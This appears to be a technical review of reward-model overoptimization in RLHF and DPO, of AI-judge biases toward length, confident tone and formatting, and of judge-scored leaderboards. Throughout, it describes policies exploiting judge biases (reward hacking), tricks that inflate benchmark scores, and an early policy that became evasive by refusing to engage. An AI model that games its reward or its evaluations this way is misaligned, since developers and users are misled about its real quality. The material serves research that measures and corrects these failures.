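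*Constitutional AI* also includes a rare set of human ratings for successive snapshots from a run trained partly on AI labels. Crowdworkers compared responses from different snapshots, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings. The late decline in harmlessness that they discuss occurred in the policies trained only on human feedback. One of these policies had probably become more evasive, because the people who labelled its training data had been asked simply to choose the more harmless response, and refusing to engage is harmless. The crowdworkers who rated the snapshots were told to prefer thoughtful answers. The systematic error in this case most likely came from the instructions given to human labellers.

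### People, a noisy crowd and a single GPT-4

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels more directly. The goal was a cheap simulation of human feedback that would let researchers develop training methods without paying annotators. The simulation had to reproduce what happens when models are trained on feedback from real people, including overoptimization.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, generated pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, and collected labels from 16 crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. The simulated annotators were built from three OpenAI models with varying prompts, and the researchers flipped their choices at random 25% of the time. GPT-4 with the single prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person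 did (66%).

For each source, they trained a reward model, optimized policies against it, and measured how often people or models preferred the policies' answers to those from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the labels | Variance of the labels | Who scored the curve | Rise and fall? | Win rate with human raters, one PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | People | Yes | 55% |
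| 13 simulated annotators with random flips | 0.43 | The same pool, without flips | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | The same GPT-4 prompt | No | 50% |

The variance is the average error of a new label against the majority of three others from the same source. The starting policy's win rate with human raters was 44%.

With human labels and human raters, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but the win rate didn't decline under the single GPT-4 annotator. Someone who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that the policies could safely be optimized for much longer. They would also have ranked best-of-1,024 sampling well above PPO, whereas human raters preferred PPO.

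In the last row of the table, GPT-4 both supplied the labels and scored the resulting curve. If GPT-4 was biased toward longer answers or numbered lists, the policy could have learned that bias and the win rate would have gone up. The lack of a decline shows that the reward model imitated GPT-4 well enough over the range tested. It doesn't show that a consistent AI judge is safe to optimize against, or what people would have thought of the later policies.

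People rated one policy trained on the GPT-4 labels, after 30 steps of PPO. Its win rate was 50%, which was 6 points above the starting policy and 5 points below the best policy trained on human labels. The policy trained on the noisy pool scored 43%, no better than the starting policy. GPT-4's labels were therefore clearly useful for training, at least for a short run. But people did not rate a series of policies trained on these labels, so the results don't show whether human ratings rise and then fall as a policy is optimized against AI feedback.

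### How noise in the labels becomes a bias in the reward

Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels cause overoptimization by making the reward model worse. When they tested the parts of their simulation separately, overoptimization was strongest with the random flips and the 13 annotators together, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

A reward model learns from a fixed set of labels, so it absorbs any accidental patterns in them and repeats those patterns in every score it gives. The resulting errors don't average out over a long run, as fresh noise in a judge's scores tends to.

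Suppose that in 50 pairs in the data, only one response opens with "Certainly!", and the two responses are equally good. Each label is then a coin flip, and the labels typically split about 57% to 43% one way or the other. If the split favors "Certainly!", a reward model that fits the data will give the phrase a bonus of about 0.28. At β = 0.05, that bonus raises the share of answers that open with the phrase from 10% to 97% at the optimum. With 5,000 such pairs, the typical bonus is 0.028, and the share rises only to 16%.

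The flips also weaken the genuine signal. If annotators prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 90% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that rate to 70%, and the implied difference in reward drops from 2.2 to 0.85. The accidental bonuses are then larger relative to the reward for being correct.

Random errors in the labels can therefore become systematic errors in the reward model, which a policy can exploit. These errors would differ with a new set of labels and become negligible with a large enough set, whereas a judge's bias toward a phrase such as "Certainly!" will appear in every data set, however large.

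*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite, a common summary of this contrast. The AlpacaFarm variances support the claim about noise. The claim about bias is harder to establish because people are biased too, but it would explain why a run trained on AI labels can look healthy as long as the same AI grades it.

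Overoptimization doesn't require label noise. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment contained none, but the gold reward still fell because the proxies were smaller than the gold model and had limited data. The GPT-4 curve in AlpacaFarm might also have turned down under stronger optimization.

### Few human curves since

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still very rarely have people rate successive checkpoints of a judge-trained policy. They mostly use people for smaller checks.

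Some checks compare only the beginning and end of training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy to the base policy in 50.7% of cases and the base policy in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. This is good evidence of improvement, although the annotators were not experts. But it can't show whether quality peaked at an intermediate checkpoint and then declined.

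*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) checked its automatic grader, GPT-5-nano, against two of its own researchers, who labelled 200 comparisons drawn from all the checkpoints of a run. The policy won 70.0% and 71.5% of the comparisons by their labels, close to the 68.5% by GPT-5-nano's. Agreement on individual comparisons was weaker, at about 75%. If the 200 examples came evenly from ten checkpoints, each would have 20, and its win rate would have a standard error of about 10 points. The sample is large enough to check the average win rate over the run, but too small to show how the win rate changed between checkpoints.

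*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also tested its judge against people. Three researchers rated how harmful 150 responses were without knowing the training step, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports rising rewards on held-out prompts and states that it has no independent measurements of agreement with people.

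Researchers usually replace human raters with a stronger judge, as Liu and colleagues did when they used gpt-oss-120b to follow their policies through training. Cost explains only part of this choice. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. At that price, human evaluation of ten checkpoints would cost about $2,400, though experts judging long technical answers would charge far more.

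### The same hump without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to overoptimize. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the choices it implies match the labels, so the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

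Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods as the policies moved further from the reference policy. They trained Pythia models (a family of open research models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using seven values of β. Their gold standard was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the data set. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse.

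The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to this, and with IPO, one of the two related methods, it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, which has the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two laws.

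Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the length of a response predicted log(π/π_ref), the quantity that acts as the reward in DPO, for each model. Length explained more of the variation in weaker models than in stronger ones, and more when the KL constraint was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL constraint relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so reliance on length was only one of the errors involved.

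### Generative judges in 2026

The newest curves come from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, who used judges that output their verdicts as text. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This judge matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the gold standard. They used its labels to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Finally, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy on that choice.

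Larger judges generally produced better policies by the gold standard, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. In some runs, the policy's gold rating peaked and then fell. One policy with 4 billion parameters, trained on the verdicts of a judge of the same size that reasons before answering, reached a gold Elo rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. Elo ratings are computed from wins and losses, as in chess. Many other runs were still at or near their best when the measurements ended.

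Two findings complicate the earlier results. Among five values of β from 0.1 to 0.002, the smallest, which allows the most optimization pressure, gave the highest gold rating. Those policies had therefore not yet reached the point where more pressure does harm. With judges that reason before rating, larger policies peaked earlier, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps.

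A very repetitive policy could also get a high gold rating. In one run with a judge that gives only a verdict, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold judge evaluates one pair of stories at a time, so it cannot detect that nearly all of them start alike. It may also share the preferences of the small judges, which belong to the same model family and were trained on its labels. Raychev and colleagues did not have people rate the stories.

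### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log N, so a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels don't help to choose among the others, so the gain can't exceed that from finding the best of those 2M. Since the smaller of the two limits applies,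 a developer should let the KL budget grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The limit grows slowly with more data because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, which raises the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach, either by best-of-N or by reweighting the responses exponentially. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels. They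 did not train any policies, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

The law implies that more comparisons always allow more optimization, but it assumes that labeling errors are random, and a judge with a directional bias violates that assumption. If a judge prefers a harmful feature 55% of the time, as in the earlier example, a reward model could easily miss the preference in 100 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is only half a percentage point, and the reward model learns the bias almost exactly.

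## Length, confident tone and formatting traced to the reward, 2023–2024

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 each traced a single trait from the preferences of a judge or reward model to the policy's behavior. The judges were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures are now out of date.

### Length

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small chatbot write 100 answers to each of three prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. It tended to pick the longer one, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers point out that the longer answers may have been better.

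They therefore compared GPT-4 with people, using pairs of conversations in which a person had marked the more helpful one. People also tended to choose the longer conversation. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. The researchers measured the bias as

P(judge disagrees, if the person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees, if the person chose the longer)

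GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

Part of this gap could arise even if the judge had no bias. Suppose the longer conversation is better in 60% of pairs, and people pick the worse one 25% of the time. A perfect judge would then disagree with people in 33% of the pairs where they chose the shorter conversation and 18% of the pairs where they chose the longer one, which gives a score of 0.15. GPT-4's score of 0.328 is about twice that, so it probably favored length more than people did, but by less than the full 0.328.

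In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how a preference for length affects a policy. They trained reward models on three data sets, then used PPO with a β of 0.04 to optimize 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against these reward models.

| Data set | Source of the preferences | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
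|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | People | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | A language model | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

For the last column, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Rewards within buckets would have risen if the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, but on WebGPT they hardly did. The 2% is rough because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. In a run with a β of 0.12, which lengthened the answers much less, the share was 15%, so length still explained most of the gain. On Stack the answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by extending them.

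The WebGPT row also shows that much of the amplification happened before the policy's training began. People chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair as it learned, and found that its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer answer. Length was apparently one of the few things it could learn easily from these data.

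The researchers then dropped the reward model and trained policies on length alone, with the reward

r = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the data set. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Policies trained on the learned rewards scored 58%, 58% and 63%. So reward models trained on thousands of comparisons did about as well as a formula that counts tokens.

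The graders in this test were AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which may favor long answers themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were only 48% and 52%, even though these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policies. Removing the KL penalty also lengthened answers and lowered win rates on these two data sets. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

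### Confident tone

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took good and bad answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and compared two copies of each, one with a random high score added (7 to 10, such as "Confidence: 9") and the other with a random low score (0 to 3). All the reward models they tested tended to prefer the copy with the high score, even when the answer was bad. The preference was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

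To test whether a policy would learn this, they trained Llama3-8B with PPO in two runs that used the same reward model. One run used ordinary prompts. The other asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, which let the reward model reward high scores. They then measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 9 out of 10 and it is right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.3.

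The researchers tested each policy on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives 12 comparisons with the starting model. Calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 after ordinary PPO and rose in 9 of the 12 after the run with confidence scores. This difference fits the rule that training can only amplify a feature that appears during the run. The paper describes ordinary PPO as harmful to calibration too, but its figures for Llama mostly show the opposite.

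On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the run with confidence scores raised accuracy from 41% to 44% when the model answered directly, but calibration error also rose, from 0.46 to 0.55. A consistently overconfident model's average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so by this estimate the model's average stated confidence rose from about 87% to about 99%.

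A model's calibration can also improve without its tone becoming any less confident. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The model's stated confidence was an estimated 98% or more both before and after training.

A further run gives good evidence that the reward caused the overconfidence. Leng and colleagues kept the prompts that asked for confidence scores but fine-tuned the reward model to prefer low confidence on bad answers. Training with this reward model lowered the error on TruthfulQA to 0.40. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the changes under the original reward model were mixed and generally smaller. Mistral was probably under less optimization pressure, because its β was higher (0.05, against 0.01 for Llama) and its learning rate was lower.

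People are more likely to express doubt by hedging than by ending an answer with a score out of ten. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested how hedging affects AI judges by rewriting the better of two answers to sound less certain and the worse one to sound more certain, with words such as "undoubtedly". GPT-3.5-Turbo then reversed 35% of the verdicts it had got right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 6%. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging, reversed 68%. Training a policy against Prometheus would strongly reward it for not expressing doubt.

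### Lists, bold type and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a formatting feature from answers that contained it and asked judges to compare the two versions. Across 200 pairs per feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, with emoji 87%, with a list 76%, and with an opening such as "Sure" 89%. If a feature had no effect, its figure would be about 50%.

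Formatting could also outweigh content. One prompt was a question about the length of a 60-meter building's shadow when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two correct answers, but reversed its preference when the researchers bolded parts of the weaker answer.

Reward models varied more. One preferred bold type in 98% of pairs but was neutral about lists, and another chose the version with emoji only 15% of the time. The habits a policy acquires may therefore depend on which reward model its developers use.

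The researchers created a preference for formatting with very little data. They first removed every training pair that contained bold type or lists. A reward model trained on the rest preferred bold in 57.5% of test pairs and lists in 51%. The researchers then added pairs in which the formatted version was always the preferred one.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
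|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full data set had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because formatting was the only difference within each added pair, and no other pairs contradicted the added ones.

The preference then spread to policies. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs that their reward models had ranked. The model already used a lot of bold type and lists, and used more after training with any of the four reward models, including the one whose data contained neither. They also report that best-of-N sampling exploits these preferences.

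The bias grew most when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to rank. Suppose half of a policy's answers contain a list, and the reward model prefers the list 80% of the time when two answers are equally good. If the policy writes two answers to each prompt, 65% of the winners will contain a list. If it learns to write like the winners and repeats the process, the share rises to 79% after the second round and 89% after the third. Ranking more pairs from the original policy would leave the share at about 65%. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that one round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as training on 60,000 prompts without fresh answers, and that further rounds increased it.

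### How much of the preference is legitimate

People also like some length and structure. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, a difference of 20%. The difference was 36% for answers that GPT-4 compared on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, but only 13% in another data set, where GPT-4 graded specific qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The prompts and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a judge's instructions affect how much it favors length.

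Saito and colleagues argue that length differs from attributes such as race or gender, which a fair evaluator should ignore. A complete answer to a difficult question often has to be long, so a judge with no preference for length would be a bad one. A study of bias therefore has to separate the preference for useful length from the preference for length itself.

One way to measure a judge's bias is to hold the content fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting. Their benchmark of 50% is debatable, since a list can make the same words easier to read. If people preferred the version with a list 60% of the time, a judge that preferred it 76% of the time would exceed the human rate by 16 points, but the researchers didn't ask people to compare these pairs. With Leng and colleagues' confidence scores, it is clearer what a judge should prefer, because a high confidence score makes a wrong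 answer worse.

To separate the effect of length from that of information, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on answers padded with filler and answers cut short. All five preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized the filler, while other judges favored length regardless of content. A test that used only truncated answers could not have distinguished a bias toward length from good judgment, because both lead a judge to prefer the complete answer.

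The strictest test adds the feature to the worse answer, as Zhou and colleagues did with confident tone. If the judge then switches to that answer, it has let the feature outweigh quality, which is hard to defend as a legitimate preference. The test catches only biases strong enough to reverse a verdict, so a judge can pass and still give the feature a small bonus that matters in training.

Even a preference that people share can cause problems during optimization. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content, so it will tend to gain reward from formatting first.

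### Newer judges on similar tests

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to roughly double the length of the wrong answers in RewardBench while trying to keep them wrong. A Llama judge's error rate rose from 25% to 59%, and a Mistral judge's rose from 35% to 66%. When the researchers cut the answers back to about their original length, the error rates fell to 25% and 30%, so the extra text caused the increase. Both judges were small models from 2024.

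Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of judges, including several leading models from 2025. The table shows how often each judge reversed a correct verdict after the researchers increased a feature in the worse answer and reduced it in the better one.

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 41% | 35% |
| Prometheus-7B | 51% | 53% | 68% |
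| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 22% | 18% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (a Llama-based reward model) | 16% | 20% | 6% |

The newer general-purpose models are much less biased than GPT-3.5, and the table probably overstates the bias that remains. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts will reverse some correct ones by chance. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 22 points. The filtering may also affect the results, since the researchers kept only rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference.

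Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not reliably predict these weaknesses. The Skywork reward model in the table and another reward model based on Llama were both right on 83% of the original pairs. But in tests of the nine kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues could test in reward models, Skywork reversed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other model reversed 23%.

Judges also share many of their biases. Lai and colleagues found ten biases in a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters and used them to rewrite wrong answers to difficult questions. Of the 6,200 resulting answer pairs, 1,341 misled the much larger Qwen3-32B whichever answer came first. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,178 as a benchmark. GPT-4o got 75% of them wrong, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a 2025 ByteDance model, got 20% wrong. These rates are far higher than a judge's normal error rate because the benchmark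 contains only pairs that had already misled a strong judge. But GPT-4o's result shows that the same biases can mislead a larger model from another company.

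## Win rates on leaderboards scored by a judge, 2023–2026

Developers also use AI judges to rank finished models. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular leaderboards, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the leaderboard reports how often the model wins. If the model was trained on the preferences of a similar judge, habits rewarded in training can also raise its win rate.

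### From verdicts to a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple instructions in English. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each instruction, the judge reads the evaluated model's answer and the baseline's in random order, then outputs the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

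*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen from 200,000 that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo had rated the chosen prompts highly for qualities such as specificity and complexity. GPT-4 Turbo is also the default judge. It first writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which produces 1,000 verdicts per model and costs about $20. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the verdicts into a win rate.

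The same model shows how shared preferences can raise a score. Suppose a policy has learned five habits that the baseline lacks, and the leaderboard's judge adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a win for each. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the log-odds are 1.0 and the policy wins 73% of the time. If the judge rewards only one of the five habits, the policy wins 55% of the time.

A judge may also favor its own answers. On AlpacaEval, Mistral Large won 33% of comparisons with the baseline when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 46% when it judged itself. Part of that increase was general leniency, since Claude 3 Opus's win rate also rose from 40% to 48% when Mistral Large was the judge. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the five tested models in the same order. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human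 voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced this bias.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length by asking what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

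The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The coefficient φ, estimated separately for each model, measures the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The length-controlled win rate is calculated by setting the length term to zero, converting the remaining log-odds into probabilities, and averaging them over the prompts.

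For example, suppose a model's answers are 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's on half the prompts and equally long on the rest. The standard deviation of the length difference is 500 characters, so the tanh function gives 0.96 for the first half and 0 for the second. Let φ be 1, the model term −0.2 and the instruction term zero. The model then wins 68% of the time when its answers are longer and 45% when they aren't, for a raw win rate of 57%. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is 45% on every prompt, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer.

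To test the correction, the researchers asked models to be as concise as possible or to answer with as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise answers: raw win rate, length-controlled | Usual answers: raw, length-controlled | Detailed answers: raw, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 21.6% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 23.2%, 33.8% |
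| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 41 points to 10. Claude 2.1 could still gain 5 points by giving more detail. Some of the remaining differences may be deserved, because a very short answer can leave out something useful.

The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

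A length correction can be exploited. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to brevity and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The model's win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary models.

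Across 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07), and a high correlation doesn't rule out a badly overrated model. If AlpacaEval ranked one model 20 places too high and kept the other 37 in the same order as the human votes, the correlation would still be 0.95. Li and colleagues found a lower correlation with human votes on 20 leading models, 0.92 even with length control.

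### Style control in human votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard the group ran using human votes. It added four features to the leaderboard's Bradley–Terry regression: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

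In LMSYS's regression of votes on style features, with the features put on a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer would win about 56% of votes between equally good models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent effect of lists came from their appearing in longer answers.

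| Model | Rank in August 2024 | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

Models with statistically similar scores can share a rank. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational, so the style coefficients may partly reflect real differences in quality. For instance, working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

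Li and colleagues added similar features to Arena-Hard as a correction. Without the correction, asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With it, the same request lowered the score from 41.7% to 39.8%. Asking for more Markdown (the markup for headers, lists and bold type) hardly changed the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected score to 34.9%. Either the extra formatting had hidden a loss of content, or the correction subtracted more than the formatting had added to the score.

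For most models, correcting for style brought the judge's rankings closer to the voters'. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with a style-controlled human ranking of 20 models on difficult prompts. The correlation rose from 0.949 to 0.986 when the judge's scores were also controlled for style. This suggests that measurable style accounted for a good part of the remaining disagreement, at least among models not selected for suspiciously high scores.

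### A small model that beat GPT-4 Turbo

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) presents a model with a suspiciously high score. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its implicit reward and needs no reference policy. The researchers started with Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, and had it write up to five answers to each prompt. The reward model ArmoRM ranked the answers, and SimPO trained Gemma to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

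| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 51.1% | 72.4% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 40.8% | 59.1% |
| Rank with human voters on Chatbot Arena | 36th | 25th |

GPT-4 Turbo thus preferred the small model's answers to its own 66% of the time, or 72% after the length correction. Under the Elo formula, a 72% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 170 points. But human voters ranked the small model 25th in mid-September 2024. Less than three weeks earlier, they had ranked AlpacaEval's baseline and Claude 3 Opus both 16th, although Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of only about 40% on AlpacaEval.

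SimPO was probably not the main cause of the high score. When Meng and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary DPO on preferences from the same reward model, it reached 67.8% on AlpacaEval and 58.9% on Arena-Hard.

Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using SimPO and ArmoRM raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 26.0% to 53.7%, but lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 78.5% to 57.4%. With a smaller learning rate, the model scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval and kept almost all of its mathematical ability. Choosing between the two versions by win rate would therefore have selected the one that was worse at mathematics. The Gemma model showed no such decline, so its gap with human voters needs another explanation.

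### Other explanations for the gap

Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that giving the same uninformative response to every prompt could achieve a high win rate on automatic benchmarks scored by a judge. But the Gemma model wrote real answers, so its score alone doesn't show that it exploited the judge's stylistic biases.

Length is an unlikely explanation. The Gemma model's answers were about a tenth shorter than the baseline's on average, and length control raised its win rate from 65.9% to 72.4%. Formatting is a better candidate, because AlpacaEval's correction doesn't adjust for it and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored bold type and lists in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Meng and colleagues give examples in which SimPO made other models' answers better structured and easier to read. They consider this an improvement, and readers might well agree.

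The prompts may explain part of the gap. A small model can answer a simple request very well and still fail on a difficult one, and people submit both kinds to Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard is only a partial check because it takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but excludes easy questions, longer conversations and languages other than English. A direct test would have people judge the same pairs of answers that GPT-4 Turbo judged. Meng and colleagues instead relied on automatic scores during development, then submitted the finished model to Chatbot Arena.

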